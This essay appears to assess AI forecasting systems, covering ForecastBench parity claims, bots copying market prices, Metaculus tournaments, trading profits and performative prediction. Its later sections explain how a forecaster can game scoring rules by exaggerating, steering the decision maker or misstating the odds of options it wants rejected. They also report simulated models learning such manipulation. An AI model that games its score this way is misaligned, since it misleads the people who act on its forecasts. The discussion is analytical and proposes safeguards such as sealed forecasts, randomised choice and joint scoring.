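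The formula overstates the evidence of skill when questions depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about US politics in 2025, with an even chance that either party wins the presidency. The forecaster can pick a winner and make every other forecast as if that party had won. Half the time it will do very well on nearly all the questions, so it is much more likely to top the leaderboard than a rival who admits not knowing who will win. A hundred such questions provide little more evidence of skill than one. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

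### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, ForecastBench is the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates using public records of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions*, which come from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The tests are live, and developers can enter systems that search the web or combine several models.

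In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in about 41% of such tests. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median.

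The result came a little earlier than the institute had projected. In October 2025 it extrapolated its trend line to parity in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally good, since a small enough test will miss almost any difference. The institute accordingly wrote that the intervals overlap a great deal, that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

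Cassi's performance also depends on the system built around its language models, which breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Someone who types a question into an ordinary chatbot isn't using a system like this.

### The human baseline

What "parity" with humans means depends on which humans the AI is compared with. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. AI systems were therefore ahead of ordinary people well before anyone claimed that they had matched the superforecasters.

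Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the superforecaster baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the facts it relies on are undisputed. The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment's forecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and randomised trials during the IARPA tournaments found that teams consistently did better than individuals.

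So the July finding is about superforecasters working alone in 2024. A team of them working now would probably score higher, and they would also have better tools. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved their accuracy by 24–28%. A human baseline collected today would partly measure how well people forecast with AI. That makes for a fair comparison if an employer is deciding whether to keep its forecasters, but a less clear one if a researcher wants to compare human with machine judgment.

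Good Judgment also complains that the questions suit machines. The institute says that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, where much of the work is looking up records and calculating how often something has happened. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some of the institute's own examples of market questions are also largely a matter of looking up records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

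The objection matters more when testing wise judgment than when someone only wants accurate answers, because a machine's ability to search the records quickly is a real advantage for getting answers right. A system that wins by checking thousands of base rates has shown diligence, but not necessarily the judgment needed when there is little data to check. Good Judgment's clients bring it problems of that kind.

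### Adjusting for difficulty

The superforecasters and the AI systems have not answered the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench, reports that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, all from the 2024 round. The AI entries answered up to 3,076 market questions in other rounds, with no overlap. ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions half the weight each, so those 57 questions count as much in the superforecasters' overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions.

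Comparing raw Brier scores (lower is better) would be misleading here because the superforecasters and the market were scored on different sets of questions. On the superforecasters' 57 questions, they scored 0.0830 and market prices scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters did better by 0.0173. Market prices scored 0.0767 across 3,175 resolved questions, so the 57 were harder than average.

ForecastBench makes the same subtraction for every entry on its main leaderboard and compares the margins. This assumes the market is equally hard to beat in every round. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better against the market when its price is near 50%, so a different mix of questions could distort the comparison. Correcting the superforecasters' margin for this changed it only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. A change in the market itself would be harder to correct for. If more traders now use AI and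 prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating the market by 0.0173 is harder now than it was then, and the comparison is unfair to AI forecasters.

The published figures need care for another reason. The leaderboard converts scores to an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + s)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions and s is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the questions it answered. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. Newer questions had turned out harder for the market, which raised C. Anyone who compared an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would have been comparing two different scales.

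### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system can therefore score respectably by repeating that price. Good Judgment cites an earlier analysis by the institute in which GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

Dominus calculated the index a forecaster would get by only copying prices. In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The ten-day-old price that a copier uses was slightly less accurate than the due-date price that ForecastBench uses for its subtraction. This difference adds 0.0076, for a total of 0.0845. The copier's index is therefore 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

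Dominus compared 527 entries with the market, each on at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Before this correction, two of the roughly 90 entries whose true advantage over the market could be zero looked significantly better. Luck alone would produce about two such results if their true advantage was zero.

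Dominus says the 442 scored worse than the price they were given. That slightly overstates the result, because the test compared them with the due-date price, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) did no better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt.

Some of ForecastBench's own test runs had even worse results. The institute runs basic models, without news or tools, on the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, and always answering 50% would score 50. With the price, the median was 68.1, still below the copier line, so on average the models' changes to the price made the forecast worse.

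Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market when tested on their own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the correction for 527 tests needn't apply to them, since other people had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were part of the design from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it already topped the same leaderboard.

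Staying close to a market price can be good judgment, because a forecaster who finds a well-informed source should usually give it a lot of weight. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A close match also doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree. But the hospital deciding about January's operations has no market to consult. It needs to know how well a system forecasts without a price, so a score that depends on one is little help.

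Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064, and a few such decisions can't establish who has better judgment.

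In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues removed pages that showed the market's price for the question. All the models they tested then did worse than the market. Where the gap was large, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of it as misreading the information the models had. These were general models in a simple set-up, so specialised systems might do better.

The institute's plans for autumn 2026 address some of the criticisms. They include a new round of superforecasts, updated dataset questions, and questions that require forecasts of several percentiles of a quantity. Percentile forecasts can reveal rare, enormous errors that an average over yes-or-no questions hides. Good Judgment expects the new round merely to "reset the clock" if the superforecasters again forecast only once and work alone. Dominus would like the institute to add the copier line to the leaderboard,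 and the institute already makes the calculation this requires.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids several of these problems in FutureEval, a series of live tournaments for bots. It also picks professional forecasters ("Pros") based on their record on the site, and they answer some of the same questions at about the same time.

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes a test in which bots forecast on 297 scored questions from January to April 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 of these, chosen at random within some scheduling limits. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, which had to answer in the last 90 minutes. Metaculus then combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten bots into another. It chose the ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, to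 avoid picking bots that had simply been lucky.

The teams' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 72% and the Pros 80%, the score is −10.5. A negative average means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | How much less probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, roughly |
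|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

Wilson (2026) reported the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The Pros led by 0.26 points a question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's Pros had won every season "by a large margin", which was true of the first four seasons but not of the latest two.

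The true gap could be several points in either direction, so the summer gap of 0.26 does not prove a tie. The 95% interval for the spring gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Scores varied so much between questions that Metaculus would have needed about 800 questions, rather than 99, to establish a lead of 1.25 points. If Wilson used the same kind of test in the summer, a p-value of 0.935 implies an even wider interval, from about −6.6 to 6.1. The data do rule out, or nearly rule out, a gap as large as the 20 points of mid-2025.

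The team result makes individual bots look better than they are. In the summer, Pros took the top four places in a ranking of individual forecasters and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Averaging several forecasts removes some of each forecaster's own mistakes, and bots seem to gain more from it than Pros do. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. But adding weak bots lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

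Two details of the set-up favoured opposite sides. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so their team had more help than a group of strangers would. But Metaculus's software rejects forecasts of quantities that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the bots lost no points for their very worst numerical errors. That matters because Merrill and colleagues found wild overestimates.

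### Why a cup ranking looks different

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, while humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that it had taken him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. His bot beat four start-ups that had together raised over $15 million.

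This competition and FutureEval measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though the best humans still finished ahead of every bot in FutureEval over roughly the same months.

The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters available, and they choose how many questions to answer and how often to update. Entrants earn the most points by keeping their forecasts closest to the outcome for the longest time, so it helps to answer every question early and keep revising, which is easier for a bot than for a person with a job. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives an example from the summer 2025 cup. One bot came 37th out of 551 entrants, in the top 7%. But it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group.

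First place is also an unreliable measure of a group's ability, because a group with more entrants is more likely to win. If all the forecasters are equally good, a bot has a 50% chance of finishing first when ten bots compete against ten humans, and a 75% chance when thirty bots do. FutureEval's team comparison avoids this problem because Metaculus fixes each team's members in advance and compares the teams' averages.

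Astral Codex Ten puts the number of questions in a cup at about fifty, so luck can affect the rankings. The order of the top five can change in about two weeks. Bots were first, fourth and fifth on 20 August, according to the leaderboard that de Neufville reproduced, and first, second and fifth by 5 September.

Even with these caveats, the win supports the claim that good bots are now among the strongest entrants in an open competition. In the spring cup, an AI came third behind two humans, and a year earlier the bot in the 2025 example finished far from the top. The FutureEval comparison is much better evidence on whether bots match the best humans on equal terms, but it doesn't yet show which is better.

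### Trading profits

Some developers cite betting profits as proof of skill. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting on Kalshi wherever its AI disagreed with the market price. It also reports that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as Theo Summer, one of Preseen's founders.

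One advantage of profit over a ForecastBench score is that nobody can earn it by copying the market price. The trades are also live, so the answers can't leak, but these figures are weak evidence.

The $35 grew about 55,000-fold, or just under sixteen doublings. A trader with no skill who staked everything on each of sixteen fair even-money bets would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning them all. If a million people tried it, about fifteen would succeed. Summer surely did not trade like that, and his company's bots have done well in tournaments, so skill is a plausible explanation. But the Straits Times reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket, and we heard about him because his return was extreme. We don't know how many people with similar tools lost their money.

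FutureSearch's claim of a 6% return is more ordinary, but a return over a few months is weak evidence of forecasting skill unless we know how many bets were made and how far they depended on the same events. A trader can also skip any market where it has no opinion, while a forecaster in a test has to answer.

Finally, profit depends on the size of each bet, as the five betting rules in Raven-Agent's trading system showed. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, reports a similar result in a press release about a contest in which 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. By its count, 68% of them would have made more money with the same forecasts if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but it is what one would expect.

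### Horizons and subjects

Nearly all the good evidence comes from forecasts of the next few days or months. ForecastGym's questions close within 14 days. The questions in FutureEval's spring tournament resolved between January and May, and the cup lasts about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to forecast roughly 35 questions that resolve by the end of 2027. That contest will extend the evidence to about a year, but longer contests can't solve the difficulties raised by questions about later decades.

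FutureEval's questions cover many subjects, including elections, epidemics, law, space and cryptocurrencies. Other tests cover only one. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), for example, had six models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Because the models made their forecasts before kickoff, the results could not have leaked to them, but the test doesn't measure how well they forecast wars or interest rates.

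*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* argues that mixed question sets leave out the specialised data and tools that experts in a field rely on, and so may make AI forecasters look readier for specialist work than they are. An average over seventeen subjects could also hide the fact that a system is excellent on elections and poor on epidemics, and 99 questions are too few to check each subject separately. The spring bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on quantities (3.47), but Metaculus warns against relying even on this split because the samples are so small.

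The biggest gap in AI forecasting is on conditional questions, the kind decision makers ask most, such as whether crime will rise if a city cuts its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but expected gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

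## When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof that an honest forecast gets the best expected score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. This is safe for most of the tests described so far, because people who could change the outcome, for example by breaking a ceasefire, are unlikely to read a bot's tournament entries. But an adviser is only useful if people act on what it tells them, and their actions can change the event it forecast.

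Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and the traffic gets heavier.

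### Bank runs and heeded warnings

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. Depositors who expect a run have a reason to withdraw their money first, which means that a forecast of a run can cause one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Once readers have reacted, the actual probability is

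f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is self-consistent, or a *fixed point*, if p = f(p), so that it is still right after people have reacted to it. This example has three fixed points: 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper could publish either 10% or 90% about the same bank on the same day and be right. The depositors would much prefer 10%, but both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a wise adviser can't choose between them on honesty and accuracy alone.

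A warning can prove wrong because people heed it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe a simplified Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large wave is above 50%. The wave always comes without distancing and never comes with it. A forecast above 50% is therefore always followed by no wave, and any other forecast is followed by a wave, so no forecast can be correct. Boeken and colleagues note that this is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

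The Brier score gives perverse results here. An adviser who forecasts a 100% chance of the wave prevents it and gets a score of 1, the worst possible. One who says 51% also prevents it and gets 0.26. An adviser who says exactly 50% doesn't prevent the wave but gets 0.25, the best available score.

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Suppose a city's hospitals have a 90% chance of being overwhelmed by influenza, and a vaccination drive would cut this to 20%. An adviser forecasts 90%. If the city ignores the warning, the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.09. If the city vaccinates, the expected score is 0.65. The evidence and the forecast are the same in both cases, but the score is much worse when the advice helps. Averaging over many questions won't remove this error, because it always counts against advisers whose warnings people heed.

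The useful answer is "90% if you do nothing and 20% if you vaccinate", but a question that asks for one number doesn't allow it. If the adviser had accounted for the effect of its own warning and said 20%, the city might not have vaccinated anyone.

### Can a public forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that under fairly mild conditions a public forecast can be correct even if it affects the outcome.

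Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing of a square. The horizontal side shows the published forecast and the vertical side shows the resulting outcome, both from 0 to 1. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. The argument requires the outcome to change smoothly with the forecast. The distancing policy breaks this condition because it switches on suddenly at 50%.

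Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose that announcing p makes the probability of an event

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.2/0.4 = 50%. But if half the audience behaves as though the forecast were zero, the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.3p, and the self-consistent forecast drops to about 29%. A forecaster that misjudged its own reputation would get the answer wrong even if it understood everything else. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of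 data.

Palacio-Vera also distinguishes between people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and people who do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a traffic jam. If everyone is in the first group and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster couldn't have made a correct one in private. A good record on such questions may show only that people trust the forecaster.

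### Why the score rewards exaggeration

A forecaster that knows the formula f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p could announce 50% and be right, but the Brier score would discourage it. The event now happens with probability f(p), so the expected score is

f(p)(1 − p)² + [1 − f(p)]p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

This expression is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1, where it equals 0.20. The honest forecast therefore has the worst expected score of any the forecaster could give, and a falsely certain forecast of 0 or 1 has the best.

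To see why, we can split the expected score into the forecast's squared error, [p − f(p)]², and the uncertainty of the event itself, f(p)[1 − f(p)]:

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Squared error | Uncertainty of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
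| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

When a forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster can make the event easier to predict. Announcing 100% adds 0.04 to the error but reduces the uncertainty by 0.09.

The bank example is worse. Under the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement makes the probability of a run 94.6%, so the expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

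The log score removes the reward for reporting complete certainty but still rewards exaggeration. In the example with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the best reports under the log score are about 17% and 83%, which lead to actual probabilities of about 30% and 70%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated random situations with five possible outcomes under the Brier score. In the 948 simulations that finished, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10. A score for yes-or-no questions can be designed to keep the best report as close to the truth as one likes, but it has to penalise the same small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others.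 They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. This approach doesn't work for questions with three or more outcomes.

Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a learning algorithm that can choose its forecasts partly at random can always find calibrated ones, however they affect the outcomes. In the distancing example, a forecaster could switch at random between 50% and 51%. The wave would come half the time, so these forecasts, grouped together, would be almost perfectly calibrated. But Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible loss, as the 50% forecast does in the table.

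Whether an AI system would learn to exaggerate depends on how its developers train it. Perdomo and colleagues, who set out the theory of performative prediction in 2020, distinguish *stable* models from *optimal* ones. A stable model best fits the data that its own use produces. An optimal model has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted, so it can benefit from changing the outcomes it predicts, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

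Repeated retraining tends to produce stable models. Suppose a forecaster in the example announces 90%, observes that such events happen 74% of the time, announces 74% next, then 64%, and so on. Its forecasts will approach the honest answer of 50%. In the bank example, the same process leads to 90% from any starting point just above 60% and to 10% from any just below it, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on chance.

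A model trained only on past events gets no direct reward for influencing outcomes through its forecasts, because those events had already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways a model could still end up influencing outcomes. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best in use, including those that score well by influencing events.

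### How much influence do forecasts have?

The size of the problem depends on how much forecasts change outcomes, and the clearest cases come from outside AI. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts a study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo of the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options (contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price). The formula "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

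*How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining in the polls were more likely to vote for it. The experiment showed no sign of an underdog effect, in which a losing party attracts sympathy votes. If people respond to election forecasts in the same way, a higher forecast raises a party's chances, which is the kind of response that rewards exaggeration in the table. But a poll measures how people intend to vote now, and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a probability of winning, from an AI or anyone else.

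AI forecasts already reach markets through trades such as FutureSearch's bets on Kalshi. These bets can move the price of a contract on whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates, but they would change the outcome only if they influenced the Fed's decision. A change in the contract's price is not evidence of that influence.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody saw

The simplest remedy is to seal the forecasts until the questions resolve. Nobody can react to a sealed forecast, so the usual proof that the scoring rule is proper applies again. A sealed forecast of 90% also scores well if the city does nothing and the hospitals fill up.

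A sealed forecast can't help anyone. To limit this problem, the organisers could publish most forecasts, seal a random tenth, and score only the sealed ones. For influenza forecasts in several hundred separate towns, this would give a fair estimate of the system's accuracy, but the organisers would have to withhold warnings from some towns that needed them. The method also wouldn't work for a pandemic or a financial crisis, because there is only one event to forecast.

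Sealing forecasts also tests a slightly different skill from the one an adviser needs. The score measures how well a system predicts what happens when people haven't heard its advice, but not whether it understands how they would respond to that advice. That understanding matters a great deal when a careless announcement could start a bank run.

Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only the next few weeks, since new policies would have little effect on cases so soon. They could publish those forecasts immediately, but a shorter warning leaves less time to prevent cases.

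### Forecasting each option

Another remedy is to ask for a forecast for each possible action. The adviser in the influenza example can then say 90% without a vaccination drive and 20% with one. If the city vaccinates, only the 20% forecast counts, so taking the adviser's advice no longer lowers its score. Climate scientists make such conditional forecasts when they predict temperatures under different emissions scenarios.

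Boeken and colleagues prove that this guarantees a correct answer only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the chosen action. If the 90% warning also frightens people into staying at home, the number of admissions without a vaccination drive still depends on what the adviser said. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what she would order. A forecast that she won't enjoy the meal could lead her to order something cheap, which she then doesn't enjoy.

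A harder problem is that forecasts about rejected options can never be checked, as with the choice between Ocasio-Cortez and Newsom. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that only one decision will be made, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be compared with a sampled outcome. A forecaster can exploit this by giving a false forecast for an option and making sure nobody chooses it.

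Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose a charity will fund whichever of two programmes the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Programme A has a 50% chance of success and programme B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the charity funds A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster claims that A has a 20% chance, the charity funds B, and the forecaster's honest 25% for B has an expected score of about 0.19.

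The lie improves the score because B's result is easier to predict, and it incurs no penalty because A never gets a trial. If the forecaster did this for years, the forecasts that resolved would be perfectly calibrated, while the charity kept funding the wrong programmes. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no score that treats the outcomes symmetrically can prevent this.

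Boeken and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the problem. The charity could reward the forecaster if the funded programme succeeds and add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the programmes, so that the forecaster never gains by promoting the worse one. For less clear-cut decisions, someone would have to assign a value to every outcome before scoring could begin.

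The other way is to estimate how uncertain the outcomes were and subtract that from the Brier score. This leaves only the squared error, which is zero for the honest forecast in the table above and 0.04 for false certainty. It works if many similar towns follow the same forecast, because you can estimate how likely the event was from the share of towns where it happened, but not from a single outcome.

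*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes adding audits to the scoring and finds simple rules that discourage manipulation. The approach only works if someone is able to carry out the audits.

### Choosing the action at random

The forecaster could safely lie about programme A because the charity would then never fund A. The charity can prevent this by leaving some of its choice to chance. Researchers have studied this idea mainly for *decision markets*, where people trade on what would happen under each option and a fixed rule picks an option based on the prices. (The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government that works this way, in which citizens vote on values and traders bet on beliefs.) *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) contrasts always choosing the top-rated option with random rules that give every option some chance of being chosen.

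Yiling Chen and Ian Kash worked out in 2011 which scores keep a single expert honest under a given decision rule, including random ones. One method is to divide each score by the probability of the option that was chosen. Suppose the charity funds the programme with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If it funds the first, it divides the forecaster's Brier score by 0.9, and if it funds the second, it divides by 0.1. The expected total is

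0.9 × (score for the first)/0.9 + 0.1 × (score for the second)/0.1,

which is simply the sum of the two expected scores. The probabilities cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. With honest forecasts the sum is about 0.44. With the false 20% for programme A it is about 0.53, because that forecast now has an expected score of 0.34.

In exchange, the charity has to fund the worse programme one time in ten, which lowers its average chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. It could fund the worse programme only one time in a hundred, but the score would then count 100 times as much whenever that happened, and telling a good forecaster from a lucky one would take far more decisions.

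Hudson objects that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random. A charity might occasionally accept a weaker programme, but a health department couldn't leave an epidemic unchecked to test its adviser. The method is therefore hardest to use for decisions where good judgment matters most.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters about every option and scoring each relative to the others. With two forecasters, each gets its accuracy score minus the other's. If the chosen option is easy to predict, both do well and the benefit cancels out, so neither gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

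Suppose both forecasters tell the charity that programme A has a 20% chance of success. The charity funds B, both are right about B, and their scores cancel. But either could do better by giving the true figure for A, which is 50%. If the charity believes the higher forecast, it funds A. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one is 0.09 ahead. Hudson proves that when both forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker ends up with the best option and an honest forecast for it. The decision maker doesn't have to choose at random or put a value on every outcome.

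Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the models could improve their scores by influencing a simulated decision maker. Ordinary training made the models more accurate about the action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all the actions improved at first but then got much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved, and so did the decision maker's results throughout training. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

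This is encouraging, but the simulation was much simpler than any real decision, and the main proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different information and make mistakes. The forecasts for rejected options also remain largely untested. Hudson shows that a forecaster has no reason to lie about them and some reason to avoid extreme lies, but in the basic version it also has no reason to get them exactly right. The decision maker could give it one by sometimes choosing at random among the acceptable options, without ever having to pick a terrible one.

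Joint scoring is also better at encouraging honest forecasts than at measuring skill. Two forecasters who give the same answers both score zero, whether they are excellent or share the same mistaken beliefs. To tell a skilled pair from an unskilled one, the charity would have to return to their ordinary Brier scores, which depend partly on how predictable its chosen programmes were.

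## Questions that resolve too late or never

Every score described so far needs an outcome. Many of the questions people would most like a wise adviser to answer won't have one in time to be useful, and some will never have one. There are four kinds:

- *Distant outcomes.* Will anyone use a nuclear weapon in combat before 2097? The answer will come, but too late to show whose forecasts to trust now.
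- *Counterfactuals.* How many Americans would Covid-19 have killed in 2020 under a national mask mandate? As with options not taken, nobody can observe the answer.
- *Vague questions.* Will the eurozone be in trouble in five years? People who agree about everything that happened could still disagree about the answer.
- *Questions of ethics and philosophy.* How much does a pig's pain matter compared with a person's?

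Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a precise forecast may become impossible to check in practice while people wait for it to resolve, for instance because nobody reliably measures the quantity any more.

By the AI Impacts organisers' definition, nobody can observe the answer to a philosophical question, so waiting longer won't resolve it. If someone invents a substitute score for forecasts about 2050, people in 2050 can check whether the forecasters who scored well were right. Researchers can sometimes partly check answers to counterfactual questions by running a trial or comparing similar places with different policies. But nobody will ever be able to compare a substitute score for ethical judgment with the right answers. People in 2126 may have better arguments about pigs, but they will still have to judge those arguments by reasoning.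 Philosophers also disagree about whether ethical questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks, so it isn't clear what the score would measure.

### Early indicators

The simplest substitute for a distant outcome is an earlier one that should show where things are heading. Organisers could judge forecasts of a war between the United States and China by scoring forecasts of small naval clashes. Tetlock and colleagues defended this use of short-range forecasting in their reply to Taleb, arguing that it can highlight early warnings of catastrophe.

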